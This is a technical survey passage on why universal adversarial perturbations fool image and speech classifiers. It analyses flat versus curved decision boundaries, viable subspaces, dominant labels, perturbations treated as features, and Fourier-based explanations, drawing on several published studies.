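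The same calculation underestimates the fooling rate for random vectors from the whole image space. Their components along a boundary's normal have a standard deviation of about 5, so they should almost never reach a boundary at a distance of 52, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured a fooling rate of 10%.

Unusually close boundaries could explain this, but many images would need to have them. An image 5 units from a flat boundary has roughly a 17% chance of crossing it, and no image with a single flat boundary can have more than a 50% chance. Unless something else raises the crossing rate, a rate of 10% would require at least a fifth of the images to lie within a few units of a boundary, which seems like a lot if the typical distance is 52 or more.

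Each image has several boundaries, one with each neighboring class, but the extra ones help only if they are also close. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes and an image 52 from its nearest boundary, a theorem by Fawzi and colleagues implies that, with 98% probability, a perturbation in a random direction must have a length of at least 3,600 to cross any boundary. A random vector of length 2,000 would therefore almost always fail, even with 999 other classes. Extra boundaries help more when three or four classes nearly tie on an image, because a random vector can then cross one of them in most directions. Curvature could also contribute.

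### The sign problem

If each image has one flat boundary, v and −v cannot both fool the same image, so their fooling rates add up to at most 100%. A vector drawn at random from a subspace is as likely to be v as −v, so such vectors fool at most 50% of images on average, regardless of the subspace or the vectors' length.

The theorem concerns universal directions, which let each image use the better sign, because a fixed sign puts fewer boundaries within reach. In the CaffeNet estimate, fixing the sign reduces the share of boundaries within reach of the random vector from about 79% to about 40%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier with two equally common classes. A perturbation along one direction fools every image if its sign can vary, but only half of them if its sign is fixed, because the normals of the two classes point in opposite directions.

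The ceiling applies to the average over random vectors, and a carefully chosen vector can exceed it. If most normals have a positive component along some vector v, adding v can fool most images. The 85% fooling rate of CaffeNet's universal perturbation is therefore compatible with flat boundaries, but only if most normals have a positive component along that perturbation. The flat-boundary model is easy to test because it predicts that subtracting the same perturbation would fool at most 15% of images.

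The ceiling also disappears if an image has boundaries on two sides, even if both are flat. Consider three classes on a line with the linear scores −x for class A, 1 for class B and x for class C. An image at x = 0 belongs to B. Adding 2 moves it to C, and subtracting 2 moves it to A. In a linear classifier, adding v changes the score of class k by w_k·v for every image, where w_k is the weight vector of that class. If v is long enough, nearly every image moves to the class with the largest w_k·v. With ten equally common classes, such a v fools about 90% of images, and −v can do the same by moving them to another class.

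The published fooling rates for random vectors from normal subspaces, 38% for CaffeNet and about 48% for Vadillo and colleagues' speech network, are both below the 50% ceiling. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later found a subspace whose random vectors have fooling rates above 50%, but they built it from the boundary's curvature rather than its normals.

### Viable subspaces and the margin

The flat-boundary theorem assumes that nearly every normal lies close to the subspace and that every image is the same distance from the boundary. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* relaxes both assumptions for two-class classifiers. Its theorems apply to images with a positive score f(x), and an attack succeeds if it makes the score zero or negative.

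Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert call a subspace V viable, with parameters α and δ, if at least a share 1 − δ of the images have a gradient direction whose projection onto V has length α or more. Here δ limits the share of images whose normals have a shorter projection, not the share that the perturbation fails to fool. Some condition of this kind is necessary because a small subspace may contain no perturbation of any length that takes a given image across the boundary, as Goibert (2023) explains in *(Paper) AISTATS 2023*. For a linear classifier, this happens when V is perpendicular to the normal.

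The captured share is enough to show that a subspace is viable. Let V be the span of the top k directions, and let Z be the length of the part of a random image's gradient direction that lies inside V. The average of Z² is s_k, and Z² is never more than 1. If few images had Z ≥ α, the average could not be as large as s_k. More exactly, for any α below √s_k,

P(Z ≥ α) ≥ (s_k − α²) / (1 − α²)

Dohmatob and colleagues subtract the mean direction when they define s_k, but the inequality also holds without the subtraction.

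For example, if s_k = 0.9, at least 87% of the images have a component of 0.5 or more inside V. If s_k = 0.5, the inequality guarantees this for only 33%. The guarantee is low because it covers the worst case, in which some gradients lie entirely inside V and the others have a component just below α. If every normal has a component of 0.6 along a shared vector, s₁ is about 0.36 and the inequality guarantees a component of at least 0.3 for only 30% of the images, although all of them have 0.6.

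The argument also uses the margin, m_f(x) = f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ for an image with a positive score. The margin estimates the distance to the boundary by treating the score as linear, much as DeepFool does at each iteration. If the score is linear along the path, a step of length ε in the best direction inside V lowers it by at least αε‖∇f(x)‖, so the step reaches the boundary whenever the margin is at most αε.

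For nonlinear scores, the theorem subtracts an allowance for changes in the gradient. Suppose that the gradient changes by at most θ within a distance R of any point, and that its length is at least β for all but a share γ of the images. For a viable subspace with α > θ/β and any ε up to R,

fooling rate ≥ P( m_f(x) ≤ (α − θ/β)ε ) − δ − γ

The 2022 preprint gives a different factor, which the published version corrects to α − θ/β. A companion theorem covers scores whose gradient changes smoothly. Its factor is α/2, and it applies only up to a maximum step length, because curvature could cancel the initial fall in the score over a long enough step.

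The bound uses the whole distribution of margins, so it can account for the variation in distance that made the CaffeNet estimate inaccurate. Images near the boundary are easy to push across it even if V captures little of their normals, while distant images need a longer step or a subspace that captures more of their normals. When the score is convex, Dohmatob and colleagues also prove that if no gradient has a component larger than α inside V, the fooling rate is at most the share of images with a margin of αε or less.

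The "fooling rate" in these results counts an image as fooled if any vector in V of length at most ε fools it. Different images may use different vectors, so the rate is not always that of a universal perturbation. All the images share a direction only when k = 1, and even then the sign can differ between images. If a single direction had s₁ = 0.9, the margins were all at most 52 and the score were linear along the path, a step of length 104 along that direction would fool at least 87% of the images in the class. With ten directions and s₁₀ = 0.9, the guarantee would still be 87%, but each image might need a different combination of the ten.

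In experiments with small networks, LeNet and a ResNet, the measured fooling rates were above the calculated lower bounds. Dohmatob and colleagues calculated these bounds with θ = 0 and R = ∞, which amounts to assuming the gradient never changes. The experiments therefore suggest, but do not prove, that a flat approximation works for these networks. The theorems cover networks with random hidden weights and two-layer networks whose weights barely change during training, but not fully trained networks in general or classifiers with more than two classes.

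### A theorem in which almost any direction works

The 2022 preprint of *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* has another result that does not require shared normals. It assumes that one class occupies a compact (closed and bounded) region, with its images spread uniformly over it. Some perturbation v, about √d times shorter than a typical image, then moves nearly all of the images out of the region. The preprint adds that an attacker can pick the direction of v at random.

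The proof starts with a ball of radius 1. Adding a vector v of length ε keeps an image inside the ball only if the image lies in the overlap of the ball and a copy shifted by −v. This overlap fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − ε²/4). The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so the overlap contains at most a fraction (1 − ε²/4)^(d/2) of the images, which is less than e^(−dε²/8). In high dimensions this fraction is tiny even for a small ε. It doesn't depend on the direction of v, because a ball is symmetric in every direction.

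For other shapes, the preprint uses a classical inequality to compare the region with a ball of equal volume. The theorem then guarantees only that a suitable direction exists, not that a random one will work. For example, if a rectangle is 100 units long and 0.01 wide, a step of 1 across its width moves every point out of it, while a step of 1 along its length moves out only 1% of them.

If a class fills a ball with a radius of 50,000, the average length of an ImageNet image, the ball theorem gives a fooling rate of practically 100% for a perturbation of length 2,000 in every direction. The more cautious formula for general regions still gives more than 99.9%. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that random vectors of this length fool CaffeNet on only 10% of images.

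The assumption that images are uniformly spread is probably the main reason for the failure. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. In a ball of radius 50,000 with 150,528 dimensions, a uniformly drawn point is on average 0.33 units from the surface, compared with the 52 or 135 units estimated for real images. Because the surface curves, a random vector of length 2,000 would move such a point outward by about 40 units. This varies by about 5 units in either direction, depending on the vector's direction. The move is enough to cross a boundary 0.33 units away, but usually not one 52 units away.

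Natural images are also far from uniformly distributed. A point drawn uniformly from a large region of pixel space would look like noise, and photographs occupy only a tiny part of that space. Compactness is also a problem, because a finite number of classes must cover all of R^d, so at least one class's region is unbounded.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theorem only on points drawn uniformly from a ball, where its assumptions hold by construction. They conjecture that a weaker assumption might be enough: that the density stays above some positive value throughout the region. Photographs would presumably violate this assumption too. The version published in 2023 omits the theorem and its proof, though its conclusion still mentions the result.

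### Shared directions that training produces

The theorems so far assume the shared normals or the shape of the region. Two later results derive a shared perturbation from training, for networks with two layers of weights and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows that, in some settings, gradient flow leads to a network that a single small perturbation can fool on every training example, even though more robust networks would fit the same data. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The result requires nearly perpendicular training examples, so there must be fewer of them than input dimensions.

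In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed this restriction and proved a similar result for test examples. Their data form k clusters, each with one of two labels, and the cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. Some two-layer networks classify these data correctly and withstand perturbations with a length of order √d. Gradient flow instead finds a network that generalises well but changes its answer under a much smaller perturbation. This perturbation depends only on the data distribution, and not on the test example or the particular trained network.

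A linear classifier shows how such a direction can arise. Suppose the centres μ_j are exactly perpendicular and have labels y_j equal to 1 or −1. The weight vector w = (y₁μ₁ + … + y_kμ_k)/d gives each centre a score equal to its label. Its length is √(k/d), so every centre is √(d/k) from the boundary. With d = 10,000 and k = 100, the centres are about 141 units apart, but each is only 10 units from the boundary. The weight vector has a small component along every centre, and a perturbation along w combines the effects of all these components.

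In this linear version, examples with opposite labels need opposite signs of w, so w is a universal direction but not a universal perturbation. Frei and colleagues' proof covers nonlinear networks of any width, but only two-layer ones trained on clustered data. Neither result shows that a deep network trained on photographs acquires its shared normals this way.

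## Where boundary curvature matters

The flat-boundary theorem cannot fully explain CaffeNet's universal perturbation of length 2,000, because the normals of deep networks are spread over too many dimensions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore propose that the boundary also bends towards the images, and does so along the same directions near many of them.

### A boundary that bends towards the image

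The plane through the image x that contains r(x) and a direction v cuts the boundary in a curve, and r(x) meets this curve at a right angle. The curve's curvature measures how the boundary bends along v. It is positive if the curve bends towards the image, as a circle bends around a point inside it, and negative if the curve bends away.

Suppose v is perpendicular to r(x). If the boundary is flat, no step along v reaches it. If the boundary is an arc of a circle of radius R that encloses the image, a step of length √(2R‖r‖ − ‖r‖²) along v or −v reaches it. For an image 52 units from the boundary, the step lengths are as follows.

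| Radius of the circle | Distance to the boundary along v or −v |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 318 |
| 10,000 | 1,018 |
| 38,500 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 3,224 |
| Infinite (flat boundary) | never reached |

A boundary can look almost flat and still curve enough to be within reach of a universal perturbation. For example, a circle of radius 38,500 departs from its tangent line by only 52 units over a distance of 2,000. At the boundary point nearest to x, the radius of curvature cannot be less than ‖r‖, because some other boundary point would then be closer to x.

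### The curved-boundary theorem

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues again take the distance from each image to the boundary as the unit of length. They assume that there is an m-dimensional subspace S in which most directions have positive curvature. More exactly, for almost every image, a random v in S has a probability of at least 1 − β of giving a plane section in which the boundary bends towards the image by at least κ. The bending must continue out to a distance ρ from the image, where

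ρ = √(2 ln(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ

The theorem then guarantees a vector v of length at most ρ that changes the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ − β of the images.

The number κ is the least amount of bending. In the theorem's quadratic model of the boundary, the label changes whenever

κ‖v − r‖² + r·(v − r) ≥ 0

The points in the plane section that fail this condition form a disk that touches the boundary at x + r(x), and the image's own region must lie inside the disk. The paper gives the disk's radius as 1/κ, but the inequality implies 1/(2κ). The two differ because the quadratic model omits the factor of ½ that a Taylor expansion puts before the second derivatives.

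The proof resembles the one for flat boundaries:

1. Draw v at random from the vectors of length ρ in S.
2. With ‖r‖ = 1, the inequality becomes κρ² + (1 − 2κ)r·v ≥ 1 − κ. The first term is the progress towards the boundary that comes from its curvature, and the second is the progress that v would make towards a flat boundary.
3. The second term can be negative, because v may point away from the boundary. In m dimensions, however, r·v falls below −ρ√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) with a probability of at most δ.
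4. The curvature term grows with the square of ρ and the possible loss only with ρ itself, so a long enough v succeeds. Solving the quadratic equation gives the formula for ρ.
5. As in the flat case, at least one v does as well as the average.

The second step explains why the result is a universal perturbation and not merely a universal direction. The curvature term depends on the squared length of v, so it is the same for v and −v. If this term outweighs the other, both v and −v change the label, and the 50% ceiling for random vectors and single flat boundaries no longer applies.

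The two theorems also depend on m in opposite ways. The flat bound grows with √m, because a random vector in a larger subspace has a smaller component along each normal. The curved bound decreases as m grows, because that component may have the wrong sign and a larger m makes it smaller. The curved theorem makes no assumption about the normals.

For m = 100, δ = 0.2, β = 0 and a distance of 52, the bound is 2,000 if the disk has a radius of about 3,300. This curvature is much stronger than that for the radius of 38,500 in the table, because the theorem also covers vectors that point partly away from the boundary. If S were perpendicular to every normal, the first term of ρ would disappear and the curvature at a radius of 38,500 would be enough.

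### Finding the curved directions

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the curved subspace S_c in five steps:

1. For each training image x_i, find the nearest boundary point z_i = x_i + r(x_i).
2. Compute the Hessian H_i at z_i, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the difference between the two tied class scores. It describes how the gradient of that difference changes from point to point.
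3. Project the Hessian onto the tangent plane. This gives PH_iP, where P removes the component of a vector along the boundary normal.
4. Average the projected matrices over all the images.
5. Take the m eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Their span is S_c.

The average keeps the sign of the curvature at each image, so contributions can cancel. If the boundary bends towards half of the images along some direction and equally strongly away from the other half, that direction does not enter S_c. The average also gives more weight to images where the score difference is steep, because the method does not divide each Hessian by the length of the gradient.

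A Hessian for ImageNet images would be very large, but finding its eigenvectors does not require storing it. A standard eigenvector routine needs only products of the Hessian with vectors, which Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) approximate in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* by the difference between the gradients at two nearby points. They also point out that the boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so its exact curvature is zero or undefined everywhere. The difference of gradients measures the curvature of a smooth approximation to the boundary, much as a circle approximates a polygon with many sides. The result may therefore depend on how far apart the two points are.

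Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built S_c from 100 training images for a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10, then measured the average curvature along random directions in S_c near 1,000 validation images. This average was clearly positive when m was small, which supports the theorem's assumption but does not fully test it. The theorem requires a minimum amount of bending across most sections and out to ρ, whereas the experiment measured an average at a single boundary point. The assumption also covers second derivatives along the normal, which the projection removes.

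### Random vectors from S_c and S_f

The theorem predicts that random vectors from S_c are already universal perturbations. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scaled such vectors to one fifth of the length that random noise needs to fool LeNet on most images. When m was small, the vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of the validation images. The 2017 algorithm reached a comparable rate but needed at least 2,000 training images, 20 times as many as this method. Random vectors from the normal subspace S_f did much worse.

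The comparison with S_f is more informative than the high fooling rate alone, which would not prove that curvature is responsible. A linear classifier with ten classes can also have a fooling rate of about 90% if the perturbation is long enough, but only the component of v inside S_f affects its label, so we would not expect vectors from another subspace to do so much better. The experiment is good evidence that a linear model misses something important about LeNet, but it covers only one small network.

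Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also plotted plane sections of the boundary along perturbations from the 2017 algorithm, for LeNet and for CaffeNet on ImageNet. The boundary curved strongly towards the images in these sections and was nearly flat in sections along random vectors. The algorithm does not use curvature, so it apparently found these directions only because they fool many images. The plots show only a few examples and do not give a fooling rate for vectors from S_c on CaffeNet.

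Jetley and colleagues tested the prediction about signs more directly. They computed a separate average Hessian for each class, without the tangent projection, on four combinations of network and dataset. As they moved images along the most positively curved direction for a class, in either the positive or negative sense, more and more of the images entered that class. Steps along negatively curved directions drove images out of the class, and steps along flat directions had almost no effect over a wide range. The symmetry between positive and negative steps was approximate, and it did not always hold for MNIST, where the digits are always bright on a dark background.

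The two subspaces overlap, however. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, collected the most curved directions at 100 CIFAR-10 training images and used a singular value decomposition to extract 200 shared ones. On average, DeepFool perturbations for LeNet had 64% of their length inside the span of these directions, compared with 25% for random noise. The figure for Network in Network (NiN) was 60%. The captured share measures squared length, and by that measure the LeNet figure is about 41%, compared with 6% for noise.

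A random vector from the curved subspace therefore often has a sizeable component along the boundary normal, and some of its success probably comes from that component. But the component's sign is random, so with one flat boundary per image it could not produce a fooling rate above 50%. The rest of the 85% fooling rate requires curvature or additional boundaries.

Jetley and colleagues found a similar overlap by starting from adversarial perturbations instead of curvature. They computed singular vectors from a collection of DeepFool perturbations and projected test images onto the leading ones. Accuracy on these images followed the same trend as when images were projected onto the most curved directions. They then used the singular vectors in place of the Hessians, which made it practical to study ImageNet networks. Their ImageNet results therefore describe directions that attacks share and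 do not measure curvature.

### Why universal perturbations differ from one another

If most vectors in S_c work, there should be many different universal perturbations. Two random unit vectors in m dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/√m, which is 0.1 for m = 100 and 0.05 for m = 400. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show several perturbations drawn from S_c for CIFAR-10 whose normalised inner products are all below 0.1.

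This would also explain why five runs of the 2017 algorithm on GoogLeNet gave nearly perpendicular perturbations. All ten pairs had an inner product of at most 0.1. If the perturbations were random draws from a 100-dimensional subspace, the chance of all ten inner products being that small in size would be about 2%. With 400 dimensions, it would be about 63%. The algorithm does not draw its perturbations at random, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that the useful directions on GoogLeNet span hundreds of dimensions.

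The diversity of universal perturbations is evidence against the simplest explanation for them, that all the normals share one dominant vector, because the algorithm would then return roughly the same perturbation every time. Diversity alone does not favour curved boundaries over flat ones, because random vectors from a large S_f would also be nearly perpendicular to each other. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues add that the diversity explains why retraining a network on universal perturbations helps so little, since the network may learn to resist some directions in S_c while others still fool it.

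### Evidence that boundaries are nearly flat

*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* reaches a different conclusion, based on an experiment on MNIST. The paper uses a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, which classifies 99.3% of test digits correctly. It perturbs an image of class i into one of class j with a targeted version of the fast gradient sign method, then finds a point on the line between the two images where the network assigns both classes equal probability. For each pair of classes, it collects such points and fits a hyperplane (a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space) to them.

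The predicted R² measures the fit. It is 1 if the hyperplane predicts the points perfectly and near 0 if it predicts nothing. For 38 of 81 class boundaries, R² was at least 0.9. In an adversarially trained network, no boundary reached 0.9, and most values were close to 0. The paper concludes that the boundaries of ordinary networks are largely linear and that adversarial training destroys this linearity.

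The experiment shows that a flat surface describes many MNIST boundaries well, which supports attacks that treat the network as linear. It is weaker evidence on whether curvature helps universal perturbations. In the ImageNet example, bending by 52 units over a distance of 2,000 is enough to bring a boundary within reach, yet a hyperplane could still fit that boundary very well. A boundary could also be flat in hundreds of directions and curved in only a few, which the curved-boundary theorem allows. More than half of the boundaries also fell below 0.9.

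Dohmatob and colleagues object in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* that the curvature condition is hard to verify, because it refers to the exact nearest boundary point of each image, which is hard to find for a deep network. The criticism is fair, since DeepFool only estimates that point, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues never put a measured κ into their bound to compare the result with an actual perturbation. Dohmatob and colleagues instead limit how much the score's gradient can change, a condition that does not refer to the nearest boundary point. But their theorems treat this change only as a possible obstacle to an attack, so they cannot show that curvature makes an attack easier.

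### Measurements on other networks

The theorem needs positive curvature only within S, so a few dozen positive directions out of 3,071 are compatible with the negative average curvature found near most images. Fawzi and colleagues computed the principal curvatures, the curvatures along the perpendicular directions in which the boundary bends most and least, near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for LeNet and NiN. Most were close to zero, and the rest were more often negative than positive. The paper's text describes the average near unperturbed images as negative, although a table in the same paper labels the signs the other way round.

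In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied larger CIFAR-10 networks, a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-70. For the curvature measurements, they replaced ReLU with smooth activation functions so that the second derivatives exist. Every boundary point they examined had both positive and negative principal curvatures, and near ordinary images the average again tended to be negative.

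They also searched for directions that lead to a boundary, one at a time, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. For each of 100 test images, they stopped after finding 50. In the ResNet-50 with ordinary training, the tenth direction reached a boundary within a length of 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, for about 89% of the images. A linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine independent normals, so for such a classifier the search could find at most nine directions, apart from the effect of limits on pixel values. The boundaries around these images are therefore far from linear.

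This does not confirm the theorem. The directions differ from image to image, and the average curvature tended to be negative even within the subspaces they span. Several separate pieces of boundary around each image could explain the short distances, even if none of them bends towards the image.

Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter in both of these networks, the opposite of what the hyperplane fits suggest. The conflict may arise because principal curvatures describe the boundary at one point, while the hyperplane fit combines points found from many images. An adversarially trained network could have boundaries that are flat near each image but face in different directions near different images, so that no single plane fits them. The networks and image collections also differ, so this explanation is a guess.

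Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier curvature formulas, including one in Moosavi-Dezfooli's doctoral thesis, are wrong. They tested the formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature should be 1/R, and found large errors. The thesis formula builds the projection P from an unnormalized gradient, which is a mistake unless the gradient already has length 1. A similar formula with a unit gradient had much smaller errors for radii of 1 and 10, but larger ones for a radius of 0.1. All of this second formula's errors are exactly what would result from adding one zero, for the normal direction, to an otherwise correct list of curvatures. If the code for S_c used a proper projection, as the description of the method implies, this criticism does not affect it.

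For ImageNet, *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) estimated curvature from a network's predicted labels alone, by fitting circles to the boundary in planes that an attack explores. The average logarithm of the curvature was between 3.2 and 3.4 for a standard ResNet-50, depending on the distance from the image, and between 0.2 and 2.4 for three versions trained to resist l-infinity perturbations. This agrees with Paiton and colleagues that robust networks have flatter boundaries. But the method measures only the size of the curvature, not its sign, and does not test whether different images share the curved directions. Neither paper repeats the comparison between S_c and S_f, so the direct evidence that curved directions make better universal perturbations than normals still comes from LeNet.

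## What the shared directions contain, and why networks share them

The spectrum of boundary normals shows that many images share adversarial directions, but not what patterns those directions contain. The labels that networks give perturbed images offer a first clue.

### Dominant labels

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph of how a universal perturbation changes GoogLeNet's labels on the ImageNet validation images. Each point is a class, and an arrow runs from class i to class j if GoogLeNet labels most images of class i as j after the perturbation. The graph consists of separate pieces, and within each piece most arrows point to the same class. These dominant labels appeared even though the 2017 algorithm does not target any particular class. They guessed that the dominant labels fill large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from most images.

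Vadillo and colleagues tested this guess on their speech network, which sorts recordings into ten command words, "silence" and "unknown". They computed ten universal perturbations with a version of the 2017 algorithm. For nine of the ten, most of the fooled recordings moved to "left", "unknown" or a mixture of the two. They then classified a million random waveforms, drawing every value uniformly from the permitted range. The network labelled all of them "silence", a class that was never dominant. The other 11 classes together therefore probably fill less than 0.0003% of the input space.

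This rules out the simplest version of the guess for this network. But random waveforms don't resemble speech, and a small perturbation can only reach points near real recordings, where "left" and "unknown" could still fill much of the space.

The network also has more than one possible dominant label. When Vadillo and colleagues stopped the algorithm from stepping towards "left", "unknown" became dominant in nine of ten runs. When they excluded both, the dominant label was "up", "right" or "go". The average fooling rate fell only from 37.9% to 34.9% and then to 33.8%, so perturbations with different dominant labels can fool the network almost equally often.

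A better explanation came from giving the network a universal perturbation without a recording. The network assigned the perturbation to the dominant class with high confidence. During the algorithm's first pass, this confidence had an average correlation of 0.79 with the fooling rate and 0.91 with the share of inputs that moved to the dominant class. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because all three quantities tend to grow as the algorithm builds up the perturbation.

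The reverse experiment is more convincing. Vadillo and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it, without using any recordings, to raise the network's confidence that the noise alone belonged to a chosen class. They then added the result to recordings. Patterns for "left" and "unknown" fooled the network on 32.6% and 30.3% of recordings on average, while patterns for the other classes fooled it on 16.9% to 25.5%. The network assigned most of the misclassified recordings to the chosen class. It therefore seems more sensitive to the features of some classes than others, and those classes become dominant.

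The singular vectors also tend to push recordings toward the same two classes, "left" and "unknown". Vadillo and colleagues computed singular vectors from the frequency values of DeepFool perturbations and applied each leading vector as a perturbation. For 84% of the first 50 vectors, at least half of the fooled recordings were classified as "left" or "unknown". This was true for only 32% of the corresponding vectors from random noise. For images, *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* compares its universal perturbation for the digit 0 with the singular vectors of single-image perturbations on MNIST, and concludes that the universal and single-image attacks are aligned.

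### How a dominant label fixes the sign

Pushing all the images towards one class gives the normals a consistent sign, which a universal perturbation needs but the spectrum does not measure.

In a linear classifier whose class weight vectors w_k have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the boundary between class i and a target class t has the normal (w_t − w_i)/√2, pointing towards t. The component of this normal along w_t is about +0.71 for every original class i. Adding a·w_t to an image raises the score of class t by a and leaves the other scores unchanged. The classifier then assigns to t every image whose highest score exceeded its score for t by less than a. For an image that only just crosses into t, a·w_t is √2 times as long as the shortest vector that reaches the boundary with t.

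The choice of target class also changes the spectrum. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common classes. If each image crosses into another class chosen at random, the normals cancel on average, and the best single direction captures only 0.1% of their squared length. If every image outside class t crosses into t, the best direction captures about 50%, and the normals' components along it all have the same sign.

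The matrix N contains the normals to the nearest boundaries, and the nearest boundary often leads to a class other than the dominant one. The spectrum of N may therefore understate how well the boundaries with the dominant class agree. This could be one reason why the 2017 algorithm fools CaffeNet much more often than random vectors from the span of the first 100 singular directions. In the speech network, the leading singular vectors and the universal perturbations favour the same classes, but neither paper makes this comparison for an ImageNet network.

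The 2017 algorithm may also reinforce a dominant label once it begins to emerge. It runs DeepFool from x_i + v, and v may already have raised the score of some class. The boundary with that class is then more likely to be the nearest, so the next update is more likely to go in the same direction.

A dominant label slightly lowers the fooling rate, because images that already belong to it usually keep their label. In the speech experiments, the fooling rate for recordings from the dominant class was close to zero. With 1,000 equally common classes, this reduction in the overall rate is negligible.

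### Perturbations as features

*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a universal perturbation contains features of its own and that images act on these features like noise. This reverses the usual description, in which the perturbation is the noise.

Zhang and colleagues support this idea by comparing a network's logits, which are its class scores before it converts them to probabilities. They compute the logit vector, which has 1,000 entries for an ImageNet network, for the image alone, the perturbation alone and their sum. They then calculate the Pearson correlation between the logits of each part and those of the sum. A correlation of 1 means that one set of logits is an increasing linear function of the other, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

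They first checked the method by adding pairs of ordinary photographs and classifying the sums with VGG-19. In one example, the sum's logits had a correlation of 0.88 with those of one photograph and 0.19 with those of the other, and the sum received the first photograph's label, "wood rabbit". Among 1,000 random pairs, 445 sums received the label of one of their two photographs. In 96% of these cases, the label came from the photograph whose logits correlated more strongly with the sum's.

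Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, left a correlation of 0.91 between the logits of the original image and those of the noisy image. A universal perturbation with the target class "sea lion" had a much greater effect, although its l-infinity budget of 10/255 limits each pixel change to about 0.04. The logits of the perturbed image had a correlation close to 0 with those of the original image and a higher correlation with those of the perturbation alone. With an untargeted universal perturbation, the correlation was also higher for the perturbation than for the image, but the difference was smaller.

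When a perturbation was computed for a single image, its logits correlated only weakly with those of the perturbed image. The original image's logits remained more influential, even though the label changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a perturbation forms adversarial features only in combination with its image, whereas a universal perturbation has features by itself.

The feature account is meant as an explanation that does not rely on the geometry of the boundary, but it is compatible with the geometric account. In a linear classifier without bias terms, the logits of a perturbed image are the image's logits plus the perturbation's. If the two sets of logits are uncorrelated and the perturbation's have three times the standard deviation, the perturbed image's logits have a correlation of 0.95 with the perturbation's and 0.32 with the original image's. A small perturbation can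 produce such large variations only if it lies along directions that strongly change the differences between class scores, and these directions are the boundary normals. The feature account therefore adds a description of what the shared directions contain.

Networks may have these directions because they rely on them for accuracy. According to the summary of Jetley and colleagues' work in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), the directions that networks use to classify accurately are the same ones that make them vulnerable. If so, a network could not discard the shared directions without losing accuracy.

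In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) computed targeted perturbations for a ResNet-18 that sorts ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes. They cut random 80 by 80 pixel patches from a universal perturbation and tested each separately. The most effective patches were those that looked most like the target class, for example a bird. Universal perturbations still had some effect when shifted, whereas single-image perturbations fell to the chance level of 10% when shifted by more than eight pixels.

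Park and colleagues then measured how much of the signal helps in recognising real objects. They gave each training image a random target class, added a perturbation towards that class and changed the label to match, so the perturbation was the only part of the image related to its new label. A new network trained on these images classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly when the perturbations were specific to single images, but only 23.2% when they were universal. Universal perturbations contain some features that help with real photographs, but far fewer than single-image perturbations do.

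The new network's accuracy declined gradually, to 57.4% with perturbations computed for groups of eight images and 21.8% with groups of 32. Repetition may explain part of the difference, because a network can learn to recognise a pattern that appears in many training images without learning anything about the objects. In any case, a universal perturbation that looks like a bird to a person does not necessarily contain most of what a network uses to recognise birds.

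### Fourier patterns

Tsuzuku and Sato, in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to the Directions of Fourier Basis Functions* (2019), attribute the shared directions to network architecture. Fourier patterns are waves of a single frequency, which appear as stripes in an image. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position. Except near the image's edges, this filtering can change a wave's strength and shift its stripes, but it keeps the frequency the same.

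Suppose a filter replaces each value in a row of pixels with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. A constant row stays the same, the repeating pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 becomes half as strong, and the repeating pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 becomes all zeros. This filter is a convolution, which means it adds up shifted and scaled copies of its input. Such copies of a wave add up to a wave of the same frequency, so a convolution can change a wave's strength and position but not its frequency.

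Waves of different frequencies are perpendicular to one another both before and after the convolution, so they are the layer's singular vectors, and the factors by which the layer scales them are its singular values. This result assumes that the filter wraps around at the image's edges. Tsuzuku and Sato extend it to images with several colour channels and to stacks of layers with skip connections and normalisation, but without activation functions. If a layer reduces the resolution, each singular vector may combine a few frequencies.

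These singular vectors belong to the network's layers, not to N, but in a linear network they are closely related to those of N. If the matrix M represents the convolutional layers and w_i the final weights for class i, the boundary between classes i and j has a normal parallel to Mᵀ(w_j − w_i). Multiplying by Mᵀ scales the component along each singular vector of M by the corresponding singular value. If M amplifies one wave ten times as much as another, and the final weights do not favour either, the first wave's share of a normal's squared length is typically 100 times as large. The normals then concentrate in the waves that the layers amplify most. In this simplified case, the Fourier account explains why the singular values of N fall quickly.

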